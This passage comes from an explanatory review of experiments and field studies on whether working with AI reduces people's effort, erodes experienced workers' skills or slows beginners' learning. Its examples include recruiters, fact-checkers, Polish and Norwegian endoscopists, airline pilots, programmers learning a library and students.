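Singh and colleagues explain how a firm could measure the quantities in their model. It could estimate the AI's quality from tasks that the AI completes alone, and its failure rate from how often people have to take over. To measure skill, the firm could regularly set aside some tasks for people to do without AI and track how fast they learn and forget. The numbers in the paper are only illustrative. Singh and colleagues also assume that skill erodes in proportion to how far a worker is below the AI, so their model rules out any deskilling of top experts who are at or above the AI's level.

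Huang and Vishnoi describe their model as qualitative, and Lambiotte's thresholds depend on the speeds of learning and copying chosen for the model. All of these models assume a speed of relearning, which determines whether a group can go back. Caosun and Aral set it equal to the speed of forgetting, which is convenient but may well be wrong.

Catrinescu uses more data than the others and extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff. In the model, once everyone uses the AI, it raises juniors' productivity by 49% on routine, well-documented tasks and seniors' productivity by 19% on tasks that depend on experience and judgement. Catrinescu chose these figures to bracket the results of field experiments. As the AI takes over more of the work, juniors have fewer tasks on which they can learn to become seniors. In the main scenario, the firm loses no output from this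 until 2032, when it starts to run short of seniors. The loss is 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050. The order of events is more believable than the dates, because Catrinescu assumes the path of adoption and has no measurement of how quickly AI absorbs what senior staff know.

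## Do people try less when the AI is better?

Most of the models so far assume that people put less effort into a decision when a better AI is helping them. Dell'Acqua ran an early test of this with 181 professional recruiters, whom he hired through a freelance platform at an average of about $40 an hour. He asked each to review 44 applications for a software job and decide whom to interview, judging candidates only on mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey that includes a maths test, so he knew the right answer for every candidate. Accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

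Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter either no AI or one that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or always. He told those with an AI roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback after each, and the results come from the other 32. Recruiters had to click to open each section of an application, so he could count their clicks as well as time them.

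| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75% AI, a statistically significant difference. But they spent about as long as recruiters with no AI. So the better AI reduced effort only relative to the worse one, which had raised the time spent by half. In Athey and colleagues' model, any unbiased AI lowers effort, so the model doesn't explain why the 75% AI raised it. Perhaps recruiters who doubted the AI took longer to weigh its recommendation against their own view. They don't seem to have read much more of the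 application, because the differences in clicks are small enough to be chance.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. Recruiters with the 75% AI made one more right decision in every hundred than those with the 85% AI, which could easily be luck. The difference is statistically significant, though only just, when the measure also takes confidence into account. On that measure, decisions made with extreme confidence score 10 if right and 1 if wrong. One extra right decision in a hundred can raise the average by at most 0.09 points, but the gap is 0.21, so more than half of it must come from how sure the recruiters said they were.

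Dell'Acqua attributes most of the weaker AI's advantage to experienced recruiters. Compared with having no AI, it raised their confidence-weighted score by 0.29 points and that of less experienced recruiters by 0.12, but the second estimate is too imprecise to show that the groups differ. He also reports that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it better, although their lead over recruiters without AI was the same in both halves of the task.

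The figure for how often recruiters followed the weaker AI is also hard to believe. If the AI was right on 75 of every 100 applications, and recruiters followed it on 53 and still got 75 right, they must have overruled about 24 of its 25 mistakes. Yet recruiters working alone were wrong on more than a quarter of all applications.

### Leaving the recruiters out

Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that the comparison left out the best option, which was to use the stronger AI alone. It would have been right on 85% of applications, whereas recruiters using it were right on 74%. Collins concludes that a firm should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one and stop worrying about how to keep them attentive.

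The table shows that the recruiters lost those 11 points by overruling the stronger AI too often. They rejected its answer on 26 applications in every hundred. To end up with 74 right, they must have corrected about 8 of its 15 mistakes and replaced about 18 of its right answers with wrong ones. They would have got 85 right by accepting every answer without checking. They even overruled the perfect AI 15% of the time, after reading that it was right in more than 99% of cases, so they were not simply deferring to it.

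The experiment gives some support to the claim that people try less when the AI is better, but it doesn't show that a firm should therefore buy a worse one. Dell'Acqua could fairly reply that many firms won't leave hiring to a machine, partly because applicants can tailor their CVs to fool it, and that these firms still have to choose an AI for their recruiters. For them, his results show little difference between the better and worse AI in how often recruiters decide correctly.

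Athey and colleagues' model does not allow for mistakes like the recruiters', because its manager overrules the AI only to hire his own favourite. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had no favourites, and when they overruled the stronger AI they were wrong more than twice as often as they were right. A firm that gives such people the final say has to weigh these errors against whatever it gains from their effort.

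Collins also doubts that the AI's accuracy changed the recruiters' behaviour. Besides giving different percentages, the instructions described the stronger AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as performing "well" and making "some". Other phrases differed too. He suspects that people hardly react to the difference between 75% and 85%, and that some of the wording affected the recruiters instead. They can't have learned much about the difference from experience either, because each recruiter saw the AI's advice on only eight practice applications. On average, the weaker AI would get six of those right and the stronger one about seven.

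If Collins is right, a firm could get the extra attention just by describing a good AI more modestly. He proposes repeating the experiment with the descriptions paired with different AIs. He expects the difference in accuracy to disappear but is more hopeful that the difference in time will last.

### Fact-checking with an AI

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, updated August 2026) reports a much larger experiment. People in the United States judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could look things up online, and earned 35 cents for each right answer plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. The AI was GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model in 2024, and had no internet access. It gave the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers adjusted these probabilities to match how often such statements were true.

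In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. In the second, another 2,000 people judged 40 statements each under five arrangements, some of which hid the AI's probability.

People tried slightly less when they could see the AI's estimate of the chance that a statement was true. They spent 44.6 seconds on a statement instead of 48.3, a fall of 8%, and the share who said they had looked something up fell from 69% to 63%. Most of the drop came on statements where the AI's estimate was confident. People spent 7 seconds less when the estimate was above 75%, but only 1 second less when it was between 25% and 75%. In the first stage, people spent about 40% less time on statements that the AI rated as certain to be true than on those it put at 50%.

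That is a sensible way to save effort, and it did little damage to the quality of people's own information, leaving aside what they got from the AI. Seeing the AI's probability lowered the estimated chance that this information pointed to the right answer by about 0.1 percentage points overall, which is indistinguishable from zero. The drop was 2.7 points on the statements the AI rated as probably false.

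The participants' main mistake was relying too little on the AI. Whenever it put the probability that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had simply agreed with it. They were too sure of their own judgement, and 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting participants to weight the AI's probability correctly would have added only 0.1 points. If that holds at work, telling staff how good the AI is will help less than showing them how often they are wrong. It may not hold for professionals, since an earlier study found that radiologists judged their own ability fairly well but distrusted the AI.

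The second stage compared several ways of dividing the work. The times below are averages over all statements, including those that no person looked at.

| Who decides | Right answers | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People, without seeing the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People, after seeing the AI's probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| The AI | 73.3% | None |
| The AI where it is confident, people elsewhere without its help | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
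| The AI where it is confident, people elsewhere with its help | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The AI alone did better than people who decided every case with its help, which is the result *An Economy of AI Agents* cites, but worse than both mixed arrangements. Those two performed about equally well, so showing people the AI's probability on the doubtful cases added almost nothing. People helped by taking over cases that were hard for the AI. When the AI gave a statement a 50% probability, so that following it would be no better than tossing a coin, people were right 62% of the time.

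The experiment also provides evidence against deliberately weakening an AI. Suppose the AI gives half the statements in a batch a 50% chance of being true and the other half a 90% chance. A firm could blur this by telling people that every statement has a 70% chance. People would then have more reason to check the statements the AI had rated at 90%. Better AI did reduce people's effort in this task, but the results imply that blurring its ratings would still leave them with fewer right answers on average, because they would lose more from the vaguer information than they gained from the extra checking.

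GPT-4o is now an old model, so the researchers also estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. They took its answers to 5,000 of the statements and assumed that people would respond to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. With web search, Sol alone was right on 86.4% of statements. If people decided every case with its help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The best arrangement would pass 14% of statements to people and reach 86.7%, 0.3 percentage points more than Sol alone. Even that gain may be overstated, because 12 of the 20 apparent Sol errors that the researchers checked came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the database.

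### When a person adds something

People also made a better AI's results worse in many earlier experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

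The result depends on who was better to begin with. Where the AI was better, adding a person cost 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI alone. Where the person was better, adding the AI brought a gain of 0.46 over the person alone. One team of researchers used the same experimental design for several tasks, which shows the contrast well:

| | AI alone | People alone | People with the AI |
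|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI has got it wrong. If so, a firm's staff are most useful for checking the AI on tasks they could nearly manage without it, and they become less fit to supervise it once it is better at the task than they are.

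The meta-analysis doesn't show how much of the loss comes from people trying less, because it compares results, not effort. Nearly all of its evidence predates the current generation of AI, and about 85% concerns choices between fixed options. In tasks where people had to create something, people and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone, but this could be chance. Only three of the experiments assigned parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. The combination also did slightly better on average in these, but the result is too uncertain to be strong evidence.

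People can still add a good deal if a firm combines their answers with the AI's instead of asking them to review the AI's answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a newer study in which people and AI systems made more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 realistic cases. Groups that included both were more accurate than people or AI systems alone, because the two make different kinds of mistake. Combining separate answers also stops people from wrongly overruling the AI, but a person has to do the whole diagnosis without help.

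### Holding back for other reasons

People sometimes try less around an AI they think is worse than a person. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) showed 3,628 people in the United States and the Netherlands the same three slogans for a campaign to get people to drink more water. Half read that a marketing professional had written the slogans, and half that AI marketing software had. After rating the slogans, participants could choose to suggest one of their own.

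About 26% did so. Crediting the slogans to AI lowered the share by 3.4 percentage points, or 13%. Nearly all of the effect came from the Netherlands, where the share fell by about 4.5 points. The fall in the United States was less than 1 point and could be due to chance, as could the difference between the countries. Participants also found the task slightly less meaningful when they thought AI had written the slogans.

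These people offered fewer slogans of their own when they believed that AI had written the existing ones, even though they rated those as less creative and less persuasive, so they weren't relying on a machine they considered better. Perhaps a contribution seems less worthwhile when software has already done the creative part. The effect may not be general. Nikolova and colleagues mention an experiment by Abel and Johnson in which participants read a short story and could then type to earn the ending. Those who believed that AI had written the story typed 19% more words, though this counts only the people who chose to go on.

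In *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026), people reported less intrinsic motivation for creative work they had done with AI than for work they had done without it. This is consistent with the slogan experiment, but the study measured only feelings.

An AI can also affect effort by judging the work. Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, asked 1,491 volunteers to write a message encouraging people to give to a food bank. Some expected a group of people to evaluate it, and others expected an AI to. Some volunteers could also earn up to a dollar for a highly rated message, plus $10 if it was among the 20 best, which the charity would use.

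Volunteers who cared less about food shortages than the typical participant spent 36 to 40 seconds (12% to 14%) less on their message when an AI was going to judge it than when people were. Those who cared more spent just as long either way. Pay raised effort in general, by 42 seconds when people were the judges, but the less committed volunteers still cut back for the AI by about as much as they did without pay.

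The volunteers thought the AI would be worse at picking out effective messages, which gave them less reason to polish their own. But that belief explains only about a quarter of the drop in effort. Abel and colleagues told some of the volunteers, truthfully, that the AI would look for sympathetic, moving and relatable messages. This changed what those volunteers thought the AI would reward, but they worked no harder.

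A manager who sees staff try less when working alongside an AI therefore can't tell what to do without knowing why. If they try less because the AI is good, improving it will reduce their effort further. If the reason is that they think it can't judge their work, proving that it can might help, though the volunteers' response to being told about its criteria isn't encouraging.

### Who had the final say

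None of these experiments tests whether people work harder when they have the final say than when they are a fallback, and the case for keeping a decision from a better AI depends on that. Dell'Acqua's recruiters made the decision in every group. In the fact-checking experiment, people never saw the cases the AI decided, so they couldn't put any effort into them. The volunteers who wrote messages for the food bank never chose the winners, whether the judges were people or an AI. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the combinations of people and AI that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed.

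The closest evidence is still Fehr and colleagues' card game, in which having authority more than doubled players' effort. But the players were competing for control with another person, who had wishes and could be resented. People may care either less or more about being overruled by software.

A direct test could start from Dell'Acqua's design. The experimenter would tell half of the recruiters that their choice will stand, and the other half that the AI's choice will stand unless it fails to make one. Both groups would have to study the applications before seeing the AI's choice. The recruiters would also need preferences of their own, for example from a bonus for hiring a certain kind of candidate. Dell'Acqua and the fact-checking researchers paid people only for being right. Athey and colleagues' basic model predicts that changing only who had the final say in those experiments would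 have made no difference to effort.

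## Do experienced workers lose skills they already have?

An hour-long experiment can show people trying less, but it is too short to show them losing a skill that took years to build. To measure that loss, researchers have to test experienced workers without the AI after they have used it for months, and few have done so. The best-known attempt is the Polish study of endoscopists mentioned earlier, which covered four clinics.

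### Polish endoscopists

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors who had an average of 27.6 years of experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the patient's bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, because a higher share goes with fewer cancers later.

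In late 2021, the clinics brought in an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. They were taking part in a trial, so the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues later used the records to compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months or so before it arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after the AI arrived, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to it.

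| | Colonoscopies | Share with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6 percentage points in unaided work has a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. If the AI caused the fall, many trials of such systems may be misleading, because they compare colonoscopies with and without AI over the same period, often by the same doctors. In this study, that comparison makes the AI look helpful, since doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies with AI and 22.4% without it. But they had found adenomas more often before they had the AI.

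But the figures would look much the same if the later patients simply had fewer adenomas to find.

### Rival explanations

The study has no comparison group of doctors who went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. In one big change, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The clinics used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382.

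In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload may have tired or hurried the doctors. However, the extra patients at least partly replaced screening patients, whom the study didn't count, so the total workload may have risen much less than the number of patients it did count. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection*, an analysis of 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal, found no sign of tiredness when doctors worked without AI. They found adenomas in 39.4% of their first three patients of the day and 40.9% of later ones. With AI, the rate fell from 49.9% to 39.9%. This analysis compared patients within a single day, so it doesn't show how months of a fuller schedule affect doctors.

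A change in the patients is harder to rule out, because those from the waiting list may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. Even the reason for the colonoscopy is missing for 37% of the patients. The later group had more men, which should have raised the detection rate, but it was also slightly younger, which should have lowered it. Adjusting for the recorded differences hardly altered the result. Age alone can't explain the fall in detection. The doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by almost 30 percentage points to lower the overall rate by 6 points.

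The fall was also very uneven:

| Clinic | Before the AI arrived | Afterwards, with the AI off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% |

Detection rates fell most at the two clinics where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly be regression to the mean, since a clinic that has had an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three. A few doctors also account for most of the fall. The five women's rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could be chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, about 26 of them the women's patients.

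### Later studies

The closest thing to a follow-up is a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026), by Pedersen, Mori and colleagues. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

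For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before they used the AI, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% afterwards. (The other seven were still fairly new to the work, so the question for them is whether they learned.) The fall between the first and last periods could easily be chance. The data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2, so a relative fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

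Both results could still be right. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether by the last period, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may disappear some time after doctors stop using AI. The Norwegian doctors may also never have come to rely on the AI, since it didn't help them find more polyps. Finally, the Norwegian measure leaves out the smallest growths. In Poland, the number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) that doctors found stayed at about six per 100 colonoscopies. The Polish doctors may therefore have been missing mostly small growths that the Norwegian study would not have counted.

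A longer study by Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors for three years at a centre where half the rooms had AI. As in Poland, the researchers looked at doctors' unaided work while AI was also in use. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors who had started with high detection rates kept improving in their unaided work, and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change. But doctors can improve for many reasons over three years, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, and this could hide some harm from the AI.

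*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. One study is thin support for the confident claims people often make about deskilling. In their reply to letters from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and others, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a way to generate hypotheses and call for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

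### "Intuition rust"

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a year-long study of cancer specialists at a North American hospital system that had begun using AI to plan radiotherapy. The AI produces a plan for delivering radiation to a tumour while sparing healthy tissue, and staff review and adjust it. Forty-two people took part, eight of them administrators. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and sat in on 52 sessions in which staff talked through their work as they did it.

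Planning became 15% faster, and the plans got slightly better. But after some months, a senior oncologist said, "My intuition is rusting." He used to sense immediately when something was wrong with a complex plan, but now did so less often. Others said similar things. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists (who work out the details of each plan) said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand.

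The researchers observed some of this directly. One dosimetrist who would normally have drawn up three or four candidate plans by hand often stopped at one or two once she had seen the AI's. She may still have been able to do more, so this is evidence of reduced effort rather than lost skill. The only test of skill was an informal exercise in which "a couple of dosimetrists" made a plan from scratch without the AI. They took longer than they used to, but the paper gives no times, and there was no earlier test or comparison group. The study is good evidence that these specialists felt they were losing skill, but it can't show whether they were right or how much they had lost.

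When staff raised concerns during the study, Ehsan and colleagues added a display to the AI that showed staff what their own colleagues had decided in earlier cases and why. Participants said this made them less inclined to accept the AI's plans blindly. Some staff also took steps themselves. One planned at least one case a week without the AI, and another started a weekly bet on what the AI would propose, with a coffee for whoever came closest.

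### What pilots kept and what they lost

Aviation has a much longer record. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, including stepping in when the machine fails. Handling a failure takes more skill than routine work, but the operator no longer does the routine work that would maintain that skill. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. Singh and colleagues' model of the human fallback leads to much the same conclusion.

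*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler, 2014) tested the manual flying skills of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. The pilots could mostly still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered from the flight more often while the automation was on tended to do worse on these tasks. This suggests that pilots who keep following what the automation is doing may retain more of their skill, although attentive pilots may also have been better to begin with.

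Hand-flying can get worse too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator and measured how far they strayed from the correct path. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a pilot can fly less precisely and still have basic control of the aircraft. But neither study tested the same pilots before and after years of automation. Long-haul pilots also make fewer flights overall, so automation isn't the only reason they get less practice.

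### Lost skill or less effort?

A poor result in an unaided test can mean that people no longer know how to do the task or that they didn't try as hard. Pilots in a simulator know that someone is assessing them, so their mistakes probably reflect their ability. The Polish doctors were doing ordinary work, and loss of skill through disuse is not a very convincing explanation for their results, because they still got plenty of practice by doing almost half of the later colonoscopies in the study without AI.

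Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose real skill so quickly, and suggests that they may have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues' explanation is that doctors who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without it, which is closer to reduced effort than to lost ability. This differs from the effort crowd-out that Athey and colleagues describe. In their model, a person works hardest when there is no AI to fall back on, so the doctors, who could tell when the AI was off, should have worked hardest then. Habit could explain the difference, because someone who has learned to wait for the AI's marker may search less actively even when the AI is off. In an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, doctors' eyes travelled less over the image when they had AI, though this doesn't show what happens once it is off.

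Van de Sande and colleagues offer a milder interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors who can count on the AI to spot growths may pay more attention to other parts of the job, such as checking that the camera sees the whole lining of the bowel. This division of work is sensible while the AI is on, but it becomes dangerous if nobody keeps up the skills needed when the AI is off or wrong.

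Several kinds of test could separate these explanations:

- Record how long doctors spend inspecting the bowel. The Polish records didn't include this. Shorter inspections after the AI arrived would suggest less effort.
- Reward accuracy in the unaided test, or tell doctors that a colleague will check a recording. If their detection rate immediately returns to its old level, they hadn't lost the skill.
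- Show doctors short clips from recorded colonoscopies, before and after months of AI use, and direct their attention to the right part of the screen. If they look straight at an adenoma and no longer recognise it, they have lost some skill.

Randomly assigning some doctors to work without AI would show whether the AI causes the fall, but not why. Budzyń and colleagues recommend randomised crossover trials, in which each participant works under both conditions in a random order. These trials need long gaps between periods, because any harm from the AI could carry over into the period without it.

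### Does the skill come back?

None of these studies tracked how quickly people regained lost skills. The experienced Norwegian doctors did their last set of colonoscopies an average of about four months after the set with AI, so they could have lost some skill and regained it by then.

The loss of skill can be obvious after many years of using automation. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they had to work without it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

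How quickly skills recover matters most if the AI is unavailable for a long time. A hospital whose supplier withdraws a product could probably tolerate a few weeks of relearning. But if the AI fails during a procedure, the doctor has only the skills they have kept.

### If the AI is always there

Some lost skills stop mattering. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't be able to deal with complications, because they didn't know how to open the abdomen. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they don't need that skill, because they can treat many of those complications with the newer techniques too.

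That is a good reason not to preserve every old skill, but it applies only if the new technology can deal with its own failures. An AI that misses an adenoma gives no warning, so the patient depends on the doctor to notice it. An oncologist in Ehsan and colleagues' study said that in one month the team had caught 23 breaches of radiation dose limits that the AI had missed. In Poland, if the AI did cause the fall, using it every day would not have made up for the harm, because the doctors found fewer adenomas with it than they had previously found without it.

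An employer that will always have the AI can let its staff forget how to do tasks the AI does reliably. It still needs people who can notice when the AI is wrong, and they may have to do some of the work themselves to keep that ability. The pilots in Casner's simulator could still fly the aircraft by hand, but they had more trouble recognising that an instrument had failed.

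## Do beginners learn less when AI does the work?

The pilots in Casner's simulator had learned to fly by hand long before the study, but someone who starts a job with AI may never learn to do it alone, a problem known as never-skilling. This is easier to study than the loss of old skills, because researchers can choose something no participant knows, let some learn it with AI, and then test everyone without AI.

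### Programmers and a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, but none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks. Everyone could search the web, and half could also ask a chat assistant that would write the whole solution on request. Afterwards, they all took a quiz without AI.

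The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the group without AI about 65%. (Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives 67% for the group without AI, but the paper reports a gap of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points.) The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical programmer with AI. Shen and Tamkin think people learned the library largely by sorting out those errors.

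The AI group was only slightly faster, taking about 23 minutes on average compared with about 25 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, everyone with AI finished, while four people without it ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they had asked for:

| How they used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
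|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people who left the coding or debugging to the AI averaged 33% on the quiz. The 12 who asked it about concepts or for explanations averaged 69%, about the same as the programmers without AI. But these groups are small, and people chose how to use the AI. Keener or better programmers may ask more questions and also do better on quizzes, so the table doesn't prove that the first group would have learned more by asking for explanations.

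The programmers also had little reason to learn. They earned a flat $150 whatever they scored and were told to finish as fast as possible. In an early pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after stricter warnings. Some trainees whose employer tells them to practise without AI will probably also use it if nobody checks.

### Better practice, worse exams

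*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger trial in Turkish high schools. Nearly 1,000 students practised maths in one of three ways: ordinary classroom practice, a GPT-4 chatbot that would give answers, or a GPT-4 tutor that gave hints written by teachers.

Practice scores were 48% higher with the open chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the open chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as that group. Tsipursky (2026), in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It*, points out that a school judging the two tools by practice scores alone would have thought that both had dramatically improved learning.

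A manager who reads a trainee's AI-assisted reports can make the same mistake. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist, told Lenharo that people can perform well because "they're basically borrowing skills from the AI".

Some of the shortfall in tests like these may come from people trying less. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as maths and reading comprehension. People did better while they had AI. Once they lost it, they did worse than people who had never had it and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that they had got used to immediate answers. People who give up on a question may know more than their scores show, so it is unclear, as with the Polish endoscopists, how much of the drop reflects less skill and how much reflects less effort.

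### Where the learning lasted

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents as their firm introduced an AI that suggested replies during customer chats. The AI raised output most among the least experienced agents.

Yao (2026) notes in *When the Scaffold Stays On* that agents who had used the AI still handled chats faster during outages than they had before they got it. Less experienced agents had also begun to communicate more like the best ones. The outages are weaker evidence than a planned test because the agents who lost the AI weren't chosen at random, and speed is only part of the job. But the agents were doing their real jobs over a long period, unlike people in most trials of learning.

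Players of the board game Go also seem to have learned from AI. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) finds that players made markedly better moves after programs overtook the best humans, and that more of their moves were new to the game. Moves that differed from the AI's choice also improved sharply, which suggests that players did more than memorise the programs' moves. The study compares play before and after strong programs arrived, so it can't rule out other causes. It also doesn't establish that the new moves caused the improvement.

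Yao describes research by Gaessler and Piezunka, which found that training with chess computers raised players' ratings by roughly 11 points a year. Most of the gain went to lower-rated players, and players at world-champion level gained nothing. Yao's explanation is that a chess computer replaces the opponent, so the player still has to play. A coding assistant, by contrast, can do the programmer's own work.

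### Testing people again later

AI helped students learn in Contractor and Reyes (2026), *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, even though the assistant ran on GPT-4o, the same model as Shen and Tamkin's. The researchers gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. On a test straight afterwards, students who were allowed AI scored 63.5% and the others 56.3%. On a surprise test a week later, they scored 53.9% and the others 50.0%. If AI made no difference, a gap as large as the one on the second test would occur by chance about one time in fifteen.

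Cheating may explain part of the immediate gain, because students with AI were more likely to admit breaking the rules of the first test. Leaving out the students who admitted it cuts the gain by almost half. Nobody broke the rules of the test a week later.

Contractor and Reyes held study time nearly constant, and both groups used most of the 35 minutes. The students with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. At home, they might have stopped early. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) finds that, since generative AI appeared, students have been taking less time to finish maths problems that AI can solve, but only when nobody is watching. They also remember less of that material in later supervised tests. AI can therefore help people learn more per minute of study but also lead them to study for less time.

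Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other experiments on AI and learning. The average gain was 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. So access to AI doesn't generally stop students from learning, although many of those experiments used AI specially adapted for teaching.

The trial closest to professional work followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms for three months. David Autor, an economist at MIT, and six Google researchers randomly chose some of the lawyers to receive an AI for drafting patents. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that the AI raised the quality of their drafts by 0.34 standard deviations after 10 days and 0.38 after 90. Junior lawyers, with less than seven years' experience, improved their drafts the most.

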